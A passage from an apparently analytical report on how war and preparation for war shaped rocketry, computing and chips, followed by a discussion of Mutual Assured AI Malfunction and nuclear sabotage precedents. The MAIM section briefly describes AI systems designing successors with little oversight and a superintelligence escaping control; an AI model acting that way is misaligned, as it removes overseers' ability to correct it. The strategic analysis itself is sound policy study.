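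The raid can account for only part of those 13 months. Neufeld also blames the move underground, a shortage of launch equipment and faults in the missile, and does not estimate how much of the delay each caused. In tests that winter, V-2s were still breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. Even if the bombers had missed, Peenemünde would have spent those months producing missiles that the army could not use.

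The attack also made the next one harder, because the new factory was deep inside a mountain. An attacker who wants to delay a missile or nuclear weapons programme needs to know what is holding it up, because bombing a factory gains little time while the design still doesn't work.

### What the V-2 cost

The Mittelwerk built nearly 6,000 V-2s, and Germany fired about 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The attacks killed just over 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers. The Space Review's *An alternate, rocket-free history of spaceflight* puts the death toll at about 9,000 but gives no source.

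More people died making the V-2 than were killed by it. According to Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, at least 10,000 prisoners died building the Mittelwerk or working in it, and up to 10,000 more may have died elsewhere in the programme. In the first winter, prisoners slept in the tunnels while others blasted rock around the clock. By spring 3,000 were dead, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they died. The raid made these conditions possible, but the programme's managers had chosen to use concentration camp prisoners months earlier because they were short of workers.

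Weapons and Warfare conservatively estimates the total cost of the V-2 program at 2 billion marks, or about $500 million at the time. That was about five times what the Radiation Laboratory spent on radar research. The American atomic bomb project cost about $2 billion, which was a similar burden given the much larger American economy. Germany spent about $170,000 for each one-tonne warhead it fired, and all the warheads together carried little more explosive than a single large British air raid.

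Even the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft, was a better weapon in some ways. It cost at most a tenth as much as the V-2, and Germany launched about 22,000. British guns and fighters could shoot the V-1 down, so the Allies put a lot of effort into doing so. They spent much less on trying to stop the V-2 because they had no defence against it.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who analysed bomber losses for the Royal Air Force during the war, thought that each V-2 used at least as much skilled labour and material as a modern fighter. In The New York Review of Books, he recalled counting every V-2 explosion as "one German fighter thrown away". An American government survey estimated that making V-1s and V-2s in 1944 and 1945 took the equivalent of 24,000 fighters, two-thirds of a year's aircraft production. Dyson's rule gives a total of about 8,000 (6,000 for the V-2s and about 2,000 for the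 V-1s).

Germany could not have used all of those fighters, because it was running out of fuel and trained pilots. But even a few thousand more fighters a year earlier would probably have protected German cities better than the V-2 did. Neufeld concludes that the V-2 came too early, not too late. It could barely hit a large city, and it needed better guidance and a nuclear warhead to be worth its price.

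### The engineers after 1945

The American army reached the Mittelwerk first. It took parts for about 100 missiles and 14 tons of documents before handing the area over to Soviet troops. It also took nearly 120 of Peenemünde's engineers, chosen largely by von Braun, to Texas. They were part of Paperclip, a programme that brought at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists to the United States by the 1960s. Officials rewrote security reports on von Braun and others to get around a ban on committed Nazis.

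From April 1946 the Germans helped to launch V-2s in New Mexico, and one took the first picture of Earth from space, according to Astronomy's *Nazis and dead dogs* (2018). American crews learned from the launches how to build and fire large rockets, as The War Zone's *The V-2 Rocket* describes, but there was little money to design new ones. More money came as the Cold War grew more tense. In 1950, the year the Korean War began, the army moved von Braun's group to Alabama to develop the Redstone, a much-improved V-2 with a nuclear warhead. A version of it launched the first American satellite in 1958 and later the first American astronaut. The group then designed the Saturn rockets that took people to the Moon.

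The Soviet Union found fewer senior engineers but got the factory. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert from Peenemünde, ran an institute that was building V-2s on a restored production line in 1946. That May, Stalin secretly decided to move all the missile work to Russia, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Albring's *Gorodomlya Island* recounts that early on 22 October, Soviet troops put close to 7,000 people, German specialists from many technical fields and their families, on 92 trains. A joint Soviet-German team launched 11 V-2s near the village of Kapustin Yar in the autumn of 1947, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*, which uses the V-2's technical name.

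After that the Soviet authorities gradually shut the Germans out. They had the Germans design missiles that nobody built, and began sending them home in 1951. The Soviet Union had capable rocket engineers of its own, led by Sergei Korolev. It had fewer nuclear weapons and long-range bombers than the United States, so it had more reason to develop missiles quickly. Korolev's team launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957.

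### Did the war bring spaceflight forward?

In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld says that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher "by as much as a decade". Before the war, no company or club could have paid for a rocket of that size, and after the fighting stopped, even von Braun's group struggled for funds. Governments paid for much larger rockets in the 1950s because they wanted to deliver nuclear warheads, which were also a product of the war. A missile that could reach another continent had most of the power needed to put a satellite in orbit, so launching one cost relatively little extra.

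The fighting did little to speed up the V-2. The German army chose the missile's range and warhead in 1936 and planned to have it ready by 1943, but it wasn't ready until 1944, after five years of war. The peacetime target may have been too optimistic, but the evidence suggests that rearmament before the war and the arms race after it did more to advance rocketry than the fighting did.

The V-2 was also far too slow to reach orbit. A satellite needs nearly five times its speed, and therefore about 24 times as much energy per kilogram. Other countries had people who wanted to reach orbit. The historian Asif Siddiqi traces Sputnik to networks of Russian space enthusiasts that formed long before 1917, according to a review of his book in Humanities Underground (2011). Both the United States and the Soviet Union had rocket groups before the Germans arrived. In the United States, the Germans displaced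 some of these groups, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from the army's programme.

The Space Review argues that the V-2 held spaceflight back by committing everyone to vertically launched, liquid-fuel rockets. Its writer suggests that in a more peaceful world, engineers might have launched a jet-powered aircraft from a railway wagon, used a small rocket for the last part of the climb, and perhaps put satellites in orbit by 1950. That date is hard to believe, because it is seven years before Sputnik and the writer expects peacetime funding to be modest. But the V-2 may well have narrowed the choice of designs, since both superpowers started by copying it.

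Spaceflight therefore probably came sooner, perhaps by several years, though a decade looks like an upper limit. Most of the gain came from governments preparing for war rather than fighting one, so an author who leaves war out of a takeoff scenario still has to consider how an arms race would affect AI. Fear of a rival could lead a government to pay for a large AI project even if, like Dornberger, it had little evidence that the rival was ahead.

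Rockets built for the military also suited spaceflight. Military AI would overlap with general AI research just as closely if generals wanted systems that could plan a campaign or write software, but much less if they mainly bought simple drones.

The benefits also took years to arrive. Sputnik flew 15 years after the first successful V-2, and by then Germany had lost the war and its engineers were working for its former enemies. With a similar delay, the benefits of a war in the late 2020s would arrive after almost every date that AI forecasters now give for superintelligence, whereas the loss of chips would slow AI within a year or two.

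## Electronic computing during and after the Second World War

The Second World War sped up work on some computers and stopped work on others. Britain paid for Colossus and the United States for ENIAC, both large electronic machines, but the war cut short the development of an electronic machine in Iowa and damaged a series of computers in Berlin. After 1945, the United States paid for most American computers and nearly all the earliest computer chips as part of its preparations for war with the Soviet Union.

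Most automatic calculators of the 1930s used relays, switches in which a magnet moves a metal contact. A valve, or vacuum tube, does the same job with no moving parts. Randell (1980) says in *The COLOSSUS* that valves were about a thousand times faster. But valves sometimes failed, and many people doubted that a machine with more than a thousand of them could run reliably.

| Machine | Purpose | Switches | First worked | Effect of the war |
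|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Germany | Engineering calculations | 2,600 relays | May 1941 | Bombs destroyed it |
| Atanasoff-Berry computer, United States | Systems of linear equations | Over 300 valves | 1942, in part | Its makers left for war work |
| Colossus, Britain | Breaking a German cipher | About 1,600 valves | February 1944 | Britain built ten, then had no use for most of them |
| ENIAC, United States | Artillery firing tables | About 18,000 valves | December 1945 | The army paid for it, but the war ended first |

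### Colossus

German army commands sent their most important radio messages through a machine that enciphered each character with twelve wheels. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked out its structure without ever seeing one. To read a message, they still had to find each wheel's starting position, and five of the wheels alone had 22 million possible combinations. In late 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to test two wheels at a time, which left 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations for the first pair. Each test required counting matches across several thousand characters, so nobody could run the tests routinely by hand.

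Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, proposed an electronic solution by March 1943. Colossus read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and used valves to imitate the cipher wheels. For a message of 5,000 characters, it could test all 1,271 combinations in about 21 minutes. Later models tested five combinations at once, which cut the time to about four minutes.

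In *Contextualizing Colossus*, Haigh and Priestley (2020) use archival evidence to dispute the popular story that Flowers built Colossus at his own expense while his superiors scoffed. In February 1943 Britain's military chiefs authorised "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for work on the cipher, while the Post Office was losing 8,500 of its 42,000 engineers to conscription. Codebreakers knew about Flowers's machine from the start and were waiting for it. The final design and construction probably took only about four months, because Flowers's team had already developed many of the parts for a simpler machine.

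Colossus did its first job on 5 February 1944. A faster model followed on 1 June, five days before the Allied landings in Normandy. According to Forces News (2024), Colossus helped produce intelligence showing that Hitler expected the landings near Calais instead. By the end of the war Britain had ten of the machines, and building them had used about half of the Post Office research station's workshop capacity.

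Flowers had money and a deadline because of the war, but he had developed his skills in peacetime. He had begun research on valves for telephone switching in 1931, and the Post Office needed equipment that could run unattended around the clock. American codebreaking projects show how much this experience mattered. The US Army abandoned one electronic machine, the Freak, after two years because its counters and memory never worked reliably. The first of the US Navy's Amber machines arrived after victory. Bell Telephone Laboratories had plenty of engineering skill, but its million-dollar codebreaking system achieved little, partly because Britain would not share its methods while Bell was designing the system.

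Colossus was also too specialised to do much else. One codebreaker worked out how to make it multiply, but this took so much rewiring that it wasn't worth doing. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, think it is a mistake to call the machine a programmable computer. Most of its valves imitated one German cipher machine, which Germany stopped using when it surrendered.

### ENIAC

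ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, was developed because the US Army had too few people to calculate the printed tables that gunners used to aim at a given range in given conditions. Each table required many trajectories, and a person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate one. The women who did this work could not keep up with demand, according to the National Museum of the United States Army. ENIAC could calculate a trajectory in about 30 seconds.

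John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert of the University of Pennsylvania submitted their proposal for ENIAC in April 1943, and the army signed a contract on 5 June. The army initially committed $61,700, according to a chronology titled *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)*, but the final cost was about $487,000. heise online's *World Computer Day* describes the machine as finished on time in December 1945. By then Japan had surrendered, and ENIAC's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

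ENIAC was much more versatile than Colossus. It could add, multiply, divide and choose its next step according to a result, and researchers later used it to work on weather forecasts and wind tunnels. Its main weakness was that operators had to replug cables to change its task, which could take a day.

ENIAC therefore benefited from the war far more than it contributed to it. Few peacetime customers would have paid for a machine with 18,000 valves in 1943, when the largest electronic calculators had a few hundred. The army paid for it because of a backlog that disappeared before the machine was ready.

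### The machines that the war stopped

John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, and his student Clifford Berry wanted a machine to solve systems of linear equations, which was long and tedious work for physicists. They demonstrated a prototype in 1939. Their full machine was the first to do arithmetic with valves, and it used binary numbers, as computers do today. By 1942 the arithmetic worked, but the device that stored intermediate results on cards was unreliable. That year Atanasoff went to work on weapons research for the US Navy, and Berry took a defence job in California. Nobody finished the machine, and the college later dismantled it without patenting it.

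The idea may have survived because Mauchly visited Atanasoff in June 1941 and saw the machine. In 1973 an American judge struck down the ENIAC patent, ruling in part that Mauchly and Eckert had taken the basic idea of an electronic digital computer from Atanasoff. Historians still argue about how much Mauchly learned in Iowa. If the judge was right, the war stopped work on Atanasoff's machine but also brought funding for a much larger one that used his idea. The loss of the machine itself was probably modest, since it could solve only one kind of problem.

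Konrad Zuse, a German civil engineer, built his first computer in his parents' home. His Z3, which was working in May 1941, was the first programmable, fully automatic digital computer. It followed instructions punched into film and carried out five to ten steps a second. The Z3 cost about 50,000 marks, and an aircraft research institute paid part of this. The V-2 missile program cost about 40,000 times as much.

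Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer wanted to replace the relays with valves, but German officials refused to fund the work because they did not think it would help the war. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in December 1943. Bombing also destroyed Zuse's earlier machines and many photographs and plans. An aircraft maker had ordered a successor, the Z4, in 1942. Zuse moved the unfinished machine out of Berlin and completed it in Göttingen in April 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered. It went into regular use only in 1950, at a university in Zurich.

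The officials who turned Schreyer down had a reasonable military case. ENIAC took two and a half years from contract to first use. At that pace, a German machine begun in 1942 would have been ready in late 1944, assuming it survived the bombing. Colossus got priority partly because it was expected to produce results within months. Similar pressure for quick results nearly ended Britain's work on microwave radar in 1940.

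### Thirty years of secrecy

After the war Britain kept two Colossi for secret work and took most of the others apart. Flowers burned his drawings on official orders. In 1972 Randell, a computer scientist, asked the government to release information, but it promised only an official history, which would itself be secret. The first official photographs appeared in October 1975. Randell then had to reconstruct the story mainly from interviews with people who had spent 30 years trying to forget it, which may explain how some of the mistakes that Haigh and Priestley corrected became established. In *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013), Randell said he was sure that all the technical details were by then well known. But much of the archive was still classified in 2024, according to *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer* (The Record, 2024).

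Other engineers could not copy Colossus, but the people who worked on it kept their skills and their confidence in valves. Max Newman, who had led the codebreaking section that used Colossus, started a computer laboratory at the University of Manchester and got it some of the leftover parts. In June 1948 the university ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked on other codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park, designed a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Gordon Welchman, another senior codebreaker, moved to the United States and taught the first course on digital computers in MIT's electrical engineering department. None of them could publicly explain why they were so sure that large electronic machines would work.

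The philosopher Jack Copeland has suggested that if Colossus had become public in 1945, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. Haigh and Priestley call this fanciful, and point out that Newman valued the old machines mainly for their parts. The dates also support their view, because Britain could hardly have revealed Colossus before Germany surrendered, and only nine months later, in February 1946, the US Army demonstrated ENIAC to the press. ENIAC showed the most useful thing other engineers could have learned from Colossus, which was that more than a thousand valves could work together reliably. Secrecy may have done more harm to British engineers, because it denied them credit and made it harder for them to persuade sponsors.

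### The EDVAC report

Other engineers did copy the ENIAC team's next design, EDVAC. The team planned it while building ENIAC, whose worst fault was that an operator had to spend a day moving cables to change its task. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the team, described the plan in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. EDVAC would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so an operator could change its task by loading new instructions. Most computers still work this way.

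ENIAC was still secret, but Herman Goldstine, the army officer who oversaw the project, sent out 24 copies of the EDVAC report, and many more soon followed. In summer 1946 the University of Pennsylvania taught a course on the ideas behind EDVAC. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University read the report and attended part of the course. His British group had its own computer, EDSAC, running by May 1949, while the US Army did not get EDVAC working properly until 1951.

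Von Neumann built another version in Princeton. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos copied its design, as did RAND and two other government laboratories.

The open report hurt Eckert and Mauchly. It carried only von Neumann's name, and army lawyers later decided that it counted as a publication, so nobody could patent its ideas. This probably helped the field, since anyone could build a stored-program computer without a licence. The report's release also owed a lot to luck, because a more cautious officer could have kept it secret along with ENIAC. A government that classified AI research would likewise be keeping secret methods that its own companies might need.

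### Computers for the Cold War

During the 1950s the federal government funded about three-quarters of the American computer field, mainly for defence, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in that decade, and still paid for 35% in 1963.

The fear of war rescued Whirlwind, a computer project at MIT. It began in 1944 as part of a navy flight simulator. Its leader, Jay Forrester, learned about ENIAC, switched to a digital design and decided to build a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million, and by 1949 the project was using nearly 65% of the navy's budget for mathematics research. The navy planned to cut the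 project's yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force needed a way to track bombers. It took over most of the funding for the Whirlwind computer and eventually spent $13.8 million on it, nearly four times as much as the navy. Whirlwind became the model for the computers in SAGE, an air-defence network that combined reports from radars across North America. The first SAGE centre opened in 1958, and the network cost an estimated $8–12 billion. By the time the air force completed it in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

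SAGE was much more useful to the computer industry. IBM built 56 computers for it, earned over $500 million, and used what it had learned in an airline booking system. Whirlwind's memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, became the standard and remained so until the 1970s. The company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people in computing by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers.

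### The first customers for chips

Integrated circuits, or chips, put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented them in 1958 and 1959, mostly with their own money. The chips were expensive and unproven, and businesses had little reason to buy them. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the air force chose them for its new Minuteman II nuclear missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes a historian who credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production.

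FAB's *Foundations*, an online history of chipmaking, gives these shares for American purchases of chips by the armed forces and NASA together:

| Year | Government share |
|---|---|
| 1962 | About 100% |
| 1965 | 72% |
| 1972 | 42% |

These figures combine a missile programme with a civilian space programme, though Apollo was also a product of Cold War rivalry. Sources disagree about how much each bought. FedTech reports that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* lists Apollo as the largest user through 1965, but a catalogue entry from the same museum has Minuteman overtaking it by that year. NASA's 60% probably belongs to an earlier year, because if it had bought that share in 1965, only 12% would have been left for the armed forces and Minuteman could not have overtaken Apollo.

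The market was also small. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) forecast sales of $80–90 million that year, so a 72% share would have been worth about $60 million. This money had a large effect because it encouraged companies to invest their own. Robert Noyce, a Fairchild executive and one of the chip's inventors, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of early government funding had led to about $100 million of research spending. He knew the business well, but some of that research would surely have happened anyway.

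### War or preparation for war

Governments spent much more on computing to prepare for war during the Cold War than they had during the Second World War. IBM's computers for SAGE cost about 1,000 times as much as ENIAC, or roughly 600 times after inflation. Cold War customers also kept buying computers for decades, whereas Britain's need for Colossus ended suddenly with the war. American laboratories and factories also did not have to work under bombardment, as Zuse had in Germany.

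But the Cold War programmes built on wartime machines. Forrester might not have chosen a digital design without ENIAC, and von Neumann's report came from the ENIAC project. Zuse, Atanasoff and Flowers had all begun their research before the United States entered the war, so electronic computers would probably have appeared without the war, perhaps a few years later and on a smaller scale.

The two periods are also hard to separate completely. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes the American military's efforts to make electronics smaller and more reliable as one continuous programme from the Second World War into the 1960s. The Korean War, which began in 1950, also increased demand for computers, but it was fought far from the American companies that made them.

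AI companies already have the private customers that chipmakers lacked in 1962. Governments accounted for 72% of chip purchases in 1965. To account for the same share of investment in AI, they would have to spend more than two and a half times as much as private investors.

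## Sabotage of rival AI projects and the record of attacks on nuclear programmes

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. British bombers carried one out in 1943, when they hit Peenemünde to delay a weapon that did not yet work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten such attacks on each other's AI projects, and that the threats could keep the peace. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and AI 2027 refers its readers to it. Nobody has openly attacked a rival's project to keep it from building superintelligence, so the best evidence on whether MAIM would work comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

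### The argument for MAIM

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the theory's critics, argues that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. It might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces, leaving them with no defence. Rivals would take little comfort from promises, such as an American assurance to Russia that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

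Even a lead of a few months could alarm rivals. If AI took over AI research completely, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, that lead could grow until no rival could close it. A recursion would also be a likely time for a developer to lose control, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one that obeyed Washington. On this reasoning, China has grounds to stop an American project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go badly wrong.

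States could also act against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI.

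A developer that expected all this would also expect to lose its project before it succeeded. It might then stop short of a recursion, or let inspectors in so that its rivals wouldn't attack. The theory's proponents recommend making the arrangement more stable through talks about which projects would provoke an attack, agreed steps of escalation, and data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer civilians. They also advise states not to protect their AI projects too well.

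MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to make an AI project fail, rather than to punish an attack after it has happened, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

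MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that states will respond to rival AI projects, but doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice any interference and could go back to an earlier version. An attack on the chips would have to reach many kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and the owners could limit the damage by switching machines off. The paper's author has watched strategy games, including one based on AI 2027, in which the United States and China regularly sabotage each other. In those games, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped AI development.

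Sabotaging a project can also do only limited harm to its developer. Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs c, success is worth 100c, and sabotage works with probability s. The project is worth attempting whenever (1 − s) × 100c is more than c, so sabotage would have to work at least 99% of the time to deter it. If success were worth only 5c, 80% would be enough. This is a problem for MAIM, because the more a state believes that superintelligence brings dominance, the less a threat of delay will deter it. The attacker would then have to threaten something more valuable than the project, and MIRI considers such a threat far more likely to end in war.

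Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. Protecting its data centres would take money and time away from research. Small attacks would show it that larger ones could follow, and if it ignored them, everyone would know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but it is weaker than the original claim that the expectation of sabotage would prevent the race.

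### Red lines, hidden projects and warning time

With nuclear weapons, everyone can recognise the act that would bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI has no equivalent, because it improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. MIRI objects that this would come very late, and that the help AI gives to researchers grows smoothly. For example, METR estimated in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, but it would be hard to name the day on which such a speed-up became a reason to attack.

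Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if the threat meant to deter it was vague. If a laboratory handed its research to AI over two years, a rival would see no single event as obvious as a blackout.

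A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are easy to watch but can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

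False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival attempts a recursion in one year out of 20, and intelligence services judge correctly 90% of the time whether it has. They would raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Inspections would help a great deal, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this argument circular, because a state needs the inspections before it can tell when to carry out the threat.

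Opinions differ on how much time a rival would have to respond. MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion would run too quickly for anyone to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. In AI 2027, roughly half a year passes between AI taking over most of OpenBrain's research and the arrival of superintelligence. A well-informed rival could act in that time, but would have little time for warnings, limited attacks and negotiations between them. Arnold worries that both sides would foresee this. Each would know that the other might attack at the first sign of a breakthrough, and would be tempted to strike even earlier.

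### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out the threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without agreed steps and limits, frightened states would attack anyway, with less warning. This defence depends on whether MAIM predicts what states will do or recommends what they should do, which Wildeford and Delaney think the original paper leaves unclear. The prediction holds only if states notice the danger and are willing to risk war over it, while the recommendation only has to be better than a race with no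 rules.

MAIM could also become more dangerous with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that better AI-enabled surveillance might make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, states would have only missiles left, without the milder steps that are supposed to come first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also favours resilience, and advises the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI however it comes.

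### War as a failed bargain

Whether states would attack depends partly on why wars happen. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because they disagree about who would win and have reasons to bluff, or because they cannot trust each other to keep to it.

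A rapid change in power makes the second problem much worse. Suppose that two states are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. One of them has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war today, and a war would do each side damage worth 0.1 a year. By fighting now, it can expect 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. But its rival is about to gain an advantage in AI that will cut its chance of winning to 20%. From next year, the rival will need to offer it only 0.1 a year to keep the peace. Even if the rival hands over everything this year, the declining state gets only 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 from peace, so it does better by attacking. An even split every year would leave both sides better off than a war, but nobody can make the rival keep to it.

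If AI reduced the declining state's chance of winning only to 45%, peace would be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15, and the two states could reach a deal. The danger therefore depends on how large and how sudden the change in power would be.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies Fearon's account to a takeoff in which AI speeds up research, including military research. There may be no peaceful settlement that every side wants to keep, for example if one country will soon outmatch all the others and cannot commit to leaving them alone. In other cases a settlement exists but leaders fail to reach it, as they might if they misjudge their own strength, distrust an unprecedented arrangement, or refuse to give up any sovereignty out of national pride. Cotton-Barratt thinks the second kind of failure is easier to prevent, partly by making sure leaders understand the situation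 and by working out in advance how countries would share the power that AI brings.

Seen this way, MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing enforcement. If each side can sabotage the other's project, neither has to trust the other's promises. But this works only as long as sabotage remains possible, and a state that got far enough ahead in AI might be able to protect itself against it.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the balance between nuclear powers so much. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no state could be confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one strike, because it could never test the operation. Defenders could use decoys, move their launchers at random and keep control systems off outside networks. A perfect missile defence would be harder still,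 and an enemy could always smuggle a bomb in. Fearon worries more about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would lose some influence and perhaps some disputed territory, but would not face conquest.

Leaders might not see it that way. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that their beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its capabilities. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders were desperate, and Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race. But Mueller also thinks China might be content to let American companies go first, steal what it could and put the technology to use faster, in which case attacking those companies would be counterproductive.

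Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. MAIM would slow the race and so lengthen the period that worries Kreps, unless it came with inspections.

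Preventive war is one of six routes to war that RAND researchers examined in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). The others are:

- a state that becomes much stronger through AI sees new opportunities for aggression
- AI makes war cheaper in money and lives
- leaders start a war to distract people from the upheaval that AI causes at home
- military AI does something that nobody intended
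- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice

The researchers think none of these is likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. A later version of Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, puts the risk of preventive attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. AI 2027 makes similar assumptions, and an author who believes them has more reason than most to include a preventive attack.

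RAND's reassurance also applies only to major wars. Mueller expects smaller attacks to be harder to deter, because a state may expect to lose less by them and can hope to hide them. Cyberattacks like those in AI 2027 are therefore more plausible than an open war over AI, although they could lead to one.

### Heavy water in Norway

States have attacked nuclear programmes for more than 80 years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites sabotage against Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents for sabotage of AI, but these precedents are useful only if we know roughly how long each attack delayed its target.

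German physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor that would run on natural uranium and could have produced plutonium for a bomb. Their main source was the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. A British glider assault failed in November 1942, and all the soldiers who took part died. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos got into the plant, blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, and destroyed about 500 kg of it.

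Germany had the plant working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

Kurt Diebner, who had led reactor research for the German army, later called the loss of Norwegian heavy water the main reason Germany had no working reactor by the end of the war. Germany's last reactor experiment, in early 1945, fell short of a chain reaction. But the army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and historians such as Mark Walker stress that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required. The attacks therefore probably delayed a reactor, not a bomb that Germany was close to building. The Allies, who lost men in the attacks, did not know that Germany had more or less given up on building a bomb.

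### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, and hoped to delay an Iraqi bomb by several years.

It is unclear how much of a weapons programme there was for the raid to delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French engineers and international inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to make any in secret. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that before the raid Iraq's pursuit of a bomb lacked clear direction and a firm decision from the top. Afterwards Saddam Hussein backed a secret programme to enrich uranium, which needed no foreign reactor and which inspectors did not find. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected,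 said the effort grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of Hamza's account, so the figures are best treated as a sign of a large increase.

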